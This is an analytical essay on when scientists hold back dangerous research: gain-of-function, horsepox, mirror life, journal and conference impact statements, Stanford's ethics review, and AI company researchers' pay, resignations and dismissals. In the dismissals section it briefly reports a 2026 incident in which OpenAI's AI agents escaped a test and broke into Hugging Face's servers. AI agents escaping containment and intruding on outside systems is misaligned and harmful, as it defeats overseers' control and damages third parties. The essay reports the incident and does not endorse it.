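The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and one of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that take federal money must report any such work each year.

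### Horsepox

In 2016, scientists in Canada announced that they had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus related to smallpox. They worked with a drug company that hoped to use it to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said the work would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, to which few people are now immune. The scientists answered that another team had already shown that viruses could be synthesised, by making poliovirus in 2002. They published their paper in 2018.

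Nobody had agreed to a pause that the team could break, and nobody lost anything through restraint because nobody held back. One team could decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. The team still needed a company to fund the work, a university to provide the laboratory, a supplier to provide DNA and a journal to publish the results. Any of them could have refused, but each had its own reasons to take part and would have borne very little of the harm from a smallpox outbreak.

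A later pause could also have achieved little for horsepox, unlike for bird flu. Flu researchers could stop, argue and start again because they had not yet done the next experiment. Once the horsepox team had shown that its method worked, other scientists could not withdraw that knowledge. The American ban of 2026 covers the recreation of extinct pathogens, but a foreign team with private money would not need federal funding.

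### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living cells are built almost entirely from one set of forms, and a mirror organism would be built from the opposite set. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* why a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. Experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years, even if somebody were trying.

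In December 2024, scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror life, called for nobody to make it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts the number of scientists who made the call at 38 and reports that the international scientific community has taken up the issue. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts, warned that other kinds of research could make mirror life easier to create. The United Nations' scientific advisory board reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, noting that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material.

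Among funders, the US government has taken the clearest step. Its 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though this provision appears only in a footnote. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but Ireland reports no known project now. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the research. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become feasible want a ban or heavy restrictions. Others disagree about a ban, although the synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea.

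The disagreement is partly about where research should stop. Hardly anyone earns a living by trying to build a mirror bacterium, so few people would lose much by giving it up. But many biologists make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. Others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields could one day let someone combine them to make a mirror cell. A rule that stopped research well before that point would be safer, but it would also affect people who have grants and students now, and the restraint agreed so far has not been tested under those conditions.

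### Was restraint cheap, or did insiders change the norm?

| Case | Who bore the cost | How long it lasted | Who could defect | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers with experiments planned | 7 months | Any laboratory with the method | Safety rules attached to grants |
| Bird flu, voluntary pause | Flu researchers | About a year | Any flu laboratory that had not joined | US funding criteria |
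| Bird flu, funding pause | Researchers with US grants | About 3 years | Laboratories with other money | Review of each project, then a funding ban |
| Horsepox | Nobody | No restraint | The team itself | A US funding ban, years later |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Almost nobody so far | 2 years so far | Few now, more as methods improve | A US funding ban, with wider limits under debate |

One explanation for this pattern is that biologists hold back when they give up little by doing so. The 1974 pause was short and applied to everyone. The teams that paused in 2012 had finished their most important experiments, and mirror life is at least a decade away. Researchers went ahead when they would have given up more by stopping, as in the race for insulin and the horsepox project, which had a sponsor and a possible product.

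The rival explanation is that respected insiders changed what their colleagues considered acceptable. Grace quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who said the list of signatories of the 1974 letter reads "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Some of the signatories were postponing their own experiments, and a warning is more convincing when the people who give it stand to lose by it. The scientists who had worked towards mirror life and then called for nobody to make it also stood to lose by their warning.

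Researchers had little to lose by giving up mirror life, but its earlier history suggests that this does not fully explain their restraint. Scientists first warned about it in 1992, when it was even further off and they would have had no more to lose. Yet governments went on to fund projects for years. The 2024 warning had much more effect, perhaps because insiders gave it. It also rested on a more detailed analysis of the danger, so better evidence may have mattered as much as who presented it.

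The bird flu case shows that insiders can achieve little when a field's main work is at stake. Leading researchers began the voluntary pause, but they presented it as temporary and then went back to work. They had agreed to wait while others debated the risk, without accepting that the experiments were wrong. The government that funded the research imposed the longer pause. Even at Asilomar, eminent scientists disagreed. James Watson signed the letter calling for the pause but soon changed his mind, and he, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' final document. NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, so compliance no longer depended on persuading such scientists.

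The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Insiders can start a pause, especially if everyone stops together and outsiders are threatening stricter limits. The pause lasts as long as researchers give up little by observing it. After that, it needs the backing of a funder or a law. This interpretation rests on a handful of cases, and different cases might have suggested another.

A researcher who privately concludes that her project has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster is in a position more like Mertz's in 1971 than the 1974 signatories'. Nobody else would stop with her, and a colleague might get the credit for the work she gave up. A funder could reduce that loss by guaranteeing a replacement grant to anyone who abandons a project for safety reasons and explains why. Some people would probably use the guarantee to escape failing projects, so the funder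 would need to check their reasons.

These cases are famous because scientists stopped publicly or because others objected publicly when they did not. A biologist who quietly drops a dangerous idea usually leaves no record, and a team that pursues one may leave none until it publishes. The cases also influenced one another. *Trust in Science* notes that some of the scientists who led calls for restraint in the 1970s later joined the debate over editing human embryos and presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. Their later restraint is therefore not independent evidence that the approach works. Nobody can show that any of the restraint prevented a disaster, because nobody knows what the postponed experiments would have done.

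A fairer sample would follow every proposal that reviewers had identified as dangerous, including those that nobody outside the laboratory heard about. The American policy of 2026 requires its review board to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which could provide part of such a sample. The sample would still leave out researchers who decided not to apply.

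## What happened when funders, journals and conferences asked about risk

A researcher needs money to start a project, and she usually needs a journal or conference to publish it before she gets much credit. Funders, journals and conferences can therefore make demands of her long before any harm occurs. She will almost certainly never face a penalty for causing a disaster, but she will have to provide a risk assessment if her funder won't pay without one. Farquhar and colleagues propose a similar condition, that funders require liability insurance as part of a grant.

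The funder sees the risk assessment but not how much thought went into it. Suppose a thorough assessment takes 20 hours and a plausible paragraph takes one. If the funder accepts either, the researcher gains nothing from the other 19 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor neglected details for the same reason.

### Journals

Research is "dual-use" if people could use it to do harm as well as good. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues asked 400 randomly chosen life-science journals how they dealt with dual-use papers. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 percent had a written policy and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

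Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. This is weaker evidence of laxity than it looks, because if only 5.8 percent of those journals had received a dual-use paper, only about seven could have refused one.

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that editors and advisory bodies eventually favoured publishing the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, the bird flu experiments and the horsepox synthesis. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces part of the reason to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, under which American basic research is either open or classified. Unless export controls apply, an editor has no official way to publish a paper without its dangerous details. Classifying the 2012 bird flu papers was impractical because the scientists had already done the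 work in unclassified laboratories. Editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions.

Competition between journals also weakens any one editor's refusal. As in the unilateralist's curse, authors who keep trying need only one journal to accept.

Written policies have become more common. About half of leading life-science journals now have one on dual-use research, though only 22 percent of leading AI journals do. These figures don't show how often journals refuse papers because of risk. In September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) met publishers and editors to compare their practices, which include asking authors to declare concerns about their own work (WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the meeting). Like the written statements in the American rules on pathogen research, these declarations are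 weak because the people making them want to report no concerns.

Authors can also post a preprint, which anyone can read before peer review. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68 percent of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them. Three popular biology servers screen every paper, but for different things. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used keywords and a language model to search 52,000 preprints on the biology server bioRxiv for dual-use content. Software like this could help servers handle the volume, but someone with authority would still have to decide what to do about the papers it flagged.

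Even at a strict journal, editors see a paper only after the experiment is over. Refusing to publish may keep a method from a terrorist, but it can prevent an accident in the laboratory only if researchers expect the refusal before they begin.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

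The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and other ethical questions. Roughly 10 percent of papers opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

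Authors wrote mostly about privacy, bias, robustness and safety. In a sample of 300 statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24 percent discussed bias, 21 percent robustness and reliability, and 19 percent privacy. Ashurst and colleagues list the 30 most frequent words about social impact, and none of them refers specifically to catastrophe or extinction. "Safety" comes last on the list, appearing about once for every nine statements. Readers can't tell from a word count whether an author who wrote "safety" was thinking of a car crash or human extinction, but the counts give little sign that the requirement led many people to consider extinction.

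The statements also used more positive language than negative. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude. Some authors may have confused the requirement with the "broader impact" sections of grant applications, which usually ask for benefits. Researchers may also have had reasons to pick minor risks, or risks that did not threaten their own interests.

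Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS authors in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. About 16 percent had asked for outside help. Some who supported the requirement said that thinking the questions through was the most valuable part.

Authors had little reason to do more. Official guidance was thin, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes, and NeurIPS did not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. A separate ethics review had more power. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven only on condition that the authors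 revise the statement or remove problematic data. Most papers that reviewers did not flag would presumably have passed the same review.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate impact statement with a checklist, on which authors state, among other things, whether they discussed any negative effects on society. That discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for anything, so discussing harm left less room for results. NeurIPS was still using a checklist in 2025. Ashurst and colleagues think that one year was too short to judge what impact statements could achieve with better guidance and incentives.

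### Money held back at Stanford

American universities have ethics boards, but these protect the people researchers study. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board following these rules would have to ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk to the world even if the researcher raised it.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research, does not release a grant until the applicants have completed the review. It works as follows:

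1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. It describes risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, then sets out principles for reducing them and says how the project's design will apply those principles.
2. HAI chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merit.
3. At least two academics read each of these, one from a related field and one from a different one. They rate their level of concern and write comments.
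4. The panel either clears the project or asks the applicants to respond, and the exchange continues until it is satisfied. It can recommend against funding, though HAI makes the final decision.

The review covered 41 proposals in its first year. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

In a survey of leaders of the small projects, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. The interviews suggest that a smaller share had already made changes. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and one of these had rebuilt the project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape work still at an early stage. Another said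 the review might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37 percent of those the panel had cleared without a response would do so only if they had to. Bernstein told Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. A medical researcher was less satisfied, and said the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was judging how much a particular concern mattered and whether the benefits outweighed it.

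These results come from the team that runs the review, though it brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The study had no comparison group, and a few interviewees had applied to the programme partly because it included an ethics review. Nobody checked whether the changed projects did less harm.

Later reports describe the review's scale and subject matter but not its effects. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. HAI was still using the review for its *2026 Seed Grants*.

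Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns into 14 categories. None was specifically for catastrophe, although a disaster could fall under misuse or harm to society. One later case came close to a concern about catastrophe. A team planning software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised, with help from examples in the review's template, that someone could use it to design poisons. The team promised to monitor how people used the software, and the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The ESR then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

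### How a question turns into a form

Complaints about box-ticking are older than these schemes. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before the real work starts. They want reviewers to look at projects afterwards as well. This would help with harms that appear during or soon after a project, but a reviewer who looked back at a careless project with a one-in-a-thousand risk would almost always find that nothing had happened.

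Box-ticking can occur even when the harm is immediate and the victim can complain. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design online tasks in which workers label violent or disturbing material for AI systems. The designers relied on their own assumptions about what would upset a worker, and often learned that a task had done harm only afterwards, from indirect signs. Many thought that warning workers might make the data worse. Their professional cultures encouraged ethical gestures but rarely held anyone accountable. A virologist filling in a form about a future pandemic gets even less feedback, because the people she might harm cannot complain about something that has not happened yet.

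In the early Stanford statements, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. They did not intend to deceive, and the argument is true of a rare catastrophe, but accepting it would let every dangerous project through. The organisers therefore required applicants to say what they would do about each risk. If an applicant promises to restrict access to a tool, a panel can question that promise and a funder can check it a year later.

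The argument that someone else would do the harm anyway is harder to deal with. One Stanford team was building software to interpret satellite images, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use such models for surveillance. It argued that those governments could already collect the data to build their own, so the project added little risk. In the decision rule, this means q was close to 1. The panel pointed out that the team's argument depended on an assumption about which data such governments would prefer, but cleared the project without asking for a reply.

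At Stanford, the panel's replies to applicants probably made the most difference. Panellists raised new concerns about 26 of the 35 small projects, so a team could not assume that a risk it left out would go undiscussed. In the earlier example, suppose that a panel sends back half of the one-hour paragraphs and that each return delays the grant by a month. Writing the quick paragraph then delays the grant by two weeks on average, and many applicants would rather do the 19 hours of work. It also mattered that the panel accepted correction. When an earth scientist said that one of its questions rested on a misunderstanding of how sea level works, the panel agreed and did not insist on an answer.

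Stanford's review also came at a better time than NeurIPS's, because applicants could still change their plans. But the two cases differ in other ways. A panel reading 41 proposals can give each one more attention than a conference could easily give each of thousands of submissions, and some Stanford applicants had chosen a programme with an ethics review.

Larger funders have tried parts of the same design. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants completed an ethics checklist, and reviewers then looked at every proposal in line for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At least two outside experts carried out any full screening. These checks offer some protection against applicants who tick "no" too readily. Three British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, began reviewing applications for potential misuse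 in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public explanation of how they did it. Farquhar and colleagues add that these funders ask about near- and medium-term misuse and rely heavily on scientists to govern themselves. Their questions might therefore not cover a disaster several decades away, much as RRI tends not to cover catastrophe.

### Proposals aimed at catastrophe

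The simplest remedy is to ask about catastrophe explicitly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a worksheet for AI papers, in which researchers explain how their work could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or by improving things like safety culture. They also assess whether it would make AI systems more capable in general, since a safety project that speeds up AI as a whole may do more harm than good. Some later papers, including several by Hendrycks and colleagues, have included a completed worksheet as an appendix. This shows that researchers can fill it in, but there is no evidence here that doing so changes what they build. Unless a reader can object to the answers, the worksheet has the same weakness as the NeurIPS statements. The researchers most willing to use it are also likely to be those who already worry about catastrophe.

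In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for research that claims to make AI safer. Mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, but a model that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1 percent. Navaie's eight principles therefore include reporting failures, testing worst cases, keeping a register of what remains uncertain and having an independent team try to break any major safety claim. The requirements grow with the stakes. An exploratory paper need only label its conjectures, note its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company would use to justify releasing a model must meet the full code.

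A pilot study by Navaie suggests that alignment papers lack independent checks. Of the ten papers examined, nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Still, the gap between discussing limitations and citing outside tests fits the record of impact statements. An author can write a paragraph about limitations in an afternoon, whereas an independent test takes another team's time and might discredit the paper.

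To compensate people for that time, Navaie would give career credit and bounties to those who find flaws, and would have funders set aside perhaps 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. A flaw in a safety test is visible as soon as someone demonstrates it, so this avoids the problem that defeats most rewards for safety, which is having to wait for a disaster to see who was careful. Credit could also draw in ambitious researchers who have no particular interest in governance. But bounty hunters will look for the flaws that are easiest to find, which may have little to do with catastrophe.

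The code also includes measures against box-ticking, such as random audits of published code and data, a lottery that selects important claims for independent testing, and a public list of errors and corrections. When researchers withhold dangerous information, a committee must record why, and its members must sign their names. The audits would have to be frequent, because in simulations by Erev and colleagues, even large fines had little effect when detection was rare. A conference could check that every paper's code exists and runs, which takes little work, and save the lottery for tests that take more.

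No conference, funder or laboratory has yet tried the code. Navaie has applied its scoring system retrospectively to eight influential papers, and a second person scored three of them. Their scores agreed fairly well, which suggests that reviewers could use the system but does not show that it improves research. Navaie expects that a laboratory adopting the code alone would fall behind rivals that did not, and that regulators would be too slow to impose it. Navaie therefore favours introducing it in stages, starting with conferences that demand more evidence for the highest-stakes claims and funders that pay for independent testing.

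The code would also miss many dangerous projects, because it applies only to research that claims to improve safety. A researcher who only wants to build a more powerful model would not have to meet its requirements. For the work it does cover, Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for one group of projects and compares them with a group working under existing rules. The trial could show within a few years whether more results survive replication and authors correct more errors under the code.

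## What researchers at AI companies have done: pay, dissent and resignation

Funders, journals and conferences have little influence over frontier AI companies, which pay for their own research and can keep it private. The people who work there have careers and sometimes fortunes at stake. In 2026, a few researchers left these companies over the danger of AI, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers in disputed circumstances. More than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow down, most of them without leaving their jobs.

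### How shares reward staying

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest in stages, so researchers own each portion only after working there for a set time. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). At $2 trillion, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. A researcher whose stake vested evenly over four years would give up $15 million by leaving after one year, or $5 million by leaving after three.

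In the decision rule, a researcher's unvested shares add to c, her loss from holding back. A company can keep c high by granting new shares before the old ones vest, so that she always has unvested shares to lose.

Vested shares give a researcher a reason to keep quiet. If she owns $20 million of them and her public criticism lowers the price by 1 percent, she loses $200,000.

On the other hand, someone who is already rich can afford to resign. But people's idea of how much is enough may rise with their wealth. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), a financial adviser said that clients with a great deal of company stock worry surprisingly often that their success will end. Money also doesn't explain every move. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google had started letting some stock options vest faster to stop rivals from hiring away its best people, but doubted that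 money was why two of its most famous researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, had left. That was a journalist's impression of two unusually successful people, and money may matter more to junior researchers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose shares that had already vested, and the promise barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected refusing to cost about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

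After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises unless the promises were mutual.

OpenAI's threat to departing employees may have silenced some of them even though the company never carried it out. Outsiders cannot know how many, because the agreement was itself secret. Researchers who leave a company ordinarily forfeit unvested shares, which are pay for work they have not yet done, but OpenAI's terms let them keep pay they had already earned only if they stayed silent.

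Dropping the clause removed the most direct penalty for speaking, but people who leave still have confidentiality duties. And if they own shares in a private company, they often cannot sell them without its cooperation.

### When the employer needs the researcher

Some researchers have power over their employers because their skills are scarce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the very best drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such researchers.

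These researchers are also the ones whose refusal would achieve the most. The company cannot easily replace them, so q, the chance that someone else takes the step anyway, is lower for them than for most of their colleagues. They can find another job within days, which limits what they lose by leaving. But if they join a rival, the rival may go faster, and the danger may barely change. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects that depend on long collaboration, so the move would cause some delay.

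Staff also seem to have influenced OpenAI's politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late, a California bill on independent audits.

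OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions are ultimately driven by what it sees in its own technology. Each side has a reason to prefer its own account, since employees like to think they matter and a company does not want to look as if its staff are in charge. Executives were also facing a political backlash and a run of safety incidents, and some had concluded that regulation was coming anyway. The employees' account is plausible, but it is impossible to tell how much of the change they caused.

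Researchers can put more pressure on employers if they know what people at other companies think. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the US Department of War. They argued that the attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for tools to slow automated AI development. He thought it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who continues only because she expects her rivals to continue may reconsider when she sees that they have signed the same petition.

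By September the petition had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Nolan. But signing required little sacrifice, because nobody who signed had to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, so junior staff had little reason to fear that signing would anger their employers.

### Researchers who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there begin to vest after six, so he lost all of his. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.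 He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Each company can easily treat criticism of the whole industry as criticism of the others. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the danger of extinction, Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

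Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right that people there believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern increases with seniority, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their statements suggest that researchers at Anthropic can say such things and keep their jobs, although both men are senior and hard to replace.

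Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), written about two weeks after he left, he describes former colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks outsiders need to see inside the companies before there will be enough political will to slow down. Josh Engels similarly left Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

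By early October, Digital Market Reports had reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Some departures were not protests about catastrophe. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February, which she announced in an essay comparing the company's mistakes with Facebook's. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the same month, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read his letter. A count of "safety resignations" would therefore mix several motives.

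### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety committees and advisers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It gave no further details.

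Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

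Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs to protect some information, even from a friendly evaluator, because rivals and hostile governments want it. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. If a researcher thinks each candid conversation with an evaluator carries a 2 percent chance of losing a job worth $5 million to her, each one has an expected cost of $100,000, and she may stop having them. The letter, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been normal.

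Vague rules make this worse, because cautious people who are unsure what they may say will hold back even what is allowed. Without revealing anything about the three cases, OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing what its staff may tell an approved evaluator and whom they should ask when unsure.

### The argument for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed researchers at the leading companies in October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. A researcher who makes a model safer may therefore help her employer release it sooner and start on a more dangerous one.

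Bengio admits that he spent years minimising his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that someone else would solve them in time. In January he had told Fortune (2026) that people at AI companies are also prone to what psychologists call motivated cognition, meaning that they don't allow themselves thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are.

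He hears from each American company that it must develop the technology first because no one else would use it morally. He also rejects this claim, which could be true of at most one of them.

Bengio has a publicly known interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany, and he writes that it needs more people like his readers. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and some of the people who took his advice could work at LawZero.

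### The argument for influence from inside

Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and that these are real reasons to stay. Some jobs that only an employee can do also give a person direct influence over the technology. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and constitution of its model Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

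*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) criticizes the company at length, but first acknowledges that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month, leaving very little time for that research.

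Researchers who stay often say that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. The same reasoning weakens their claim to be useful. If a company would quickly replace a safety researcher with someone 80 percent as good, she adds only a fifth of what her work seems to achieve. She can't consistently assume that others would do the dangerous work without her but that nobody else would do the safety work. The argument for staying is stronger for someone with an unusual skill or a senior colleague's trust than for someone whose job attracts many qualified applicants.

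A researcher can also stay and object, as Hubinger and Marks did. So8res argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than a rival takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force that choice. So8res does not claim to know whether the choice is right. Coxon likewise asked his former colleagues to consider calling for "different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

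### Motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how good intentions can produce the same behaviour as self-interest. If employees sincerely believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic to them, and a safety compromise that keeps it ahead can look altruistic too. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a reason people seemed to need before they would risk falling behind.

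Zarkesh sees this in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards AI that can improve itself as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

In this account, Anthropic's employees have a reason to go on distrusting their competitors, because the better they think of them, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own speed. In the decision rule, a researcher who wants to continue can persuade herself that q is close to 1, or that her rivals' version would be worse than her own. She may never notice that she believes this partly because it is convenient. Zarkesh did not see the full extent of this until after leaving and talking to hundreds of people, including employees of other companies.

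People who leave can deceive themselves as well. Someone who has given up a well-paid job has a motive to believe the job was harmful, and will probably meet more people who agree. Zarkesh's letter is more convincing because it praises Anthropic for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh also concludes that Anthropic could now do a great deal of good if it learned to trust its competitors enough to agree on a slower pace.

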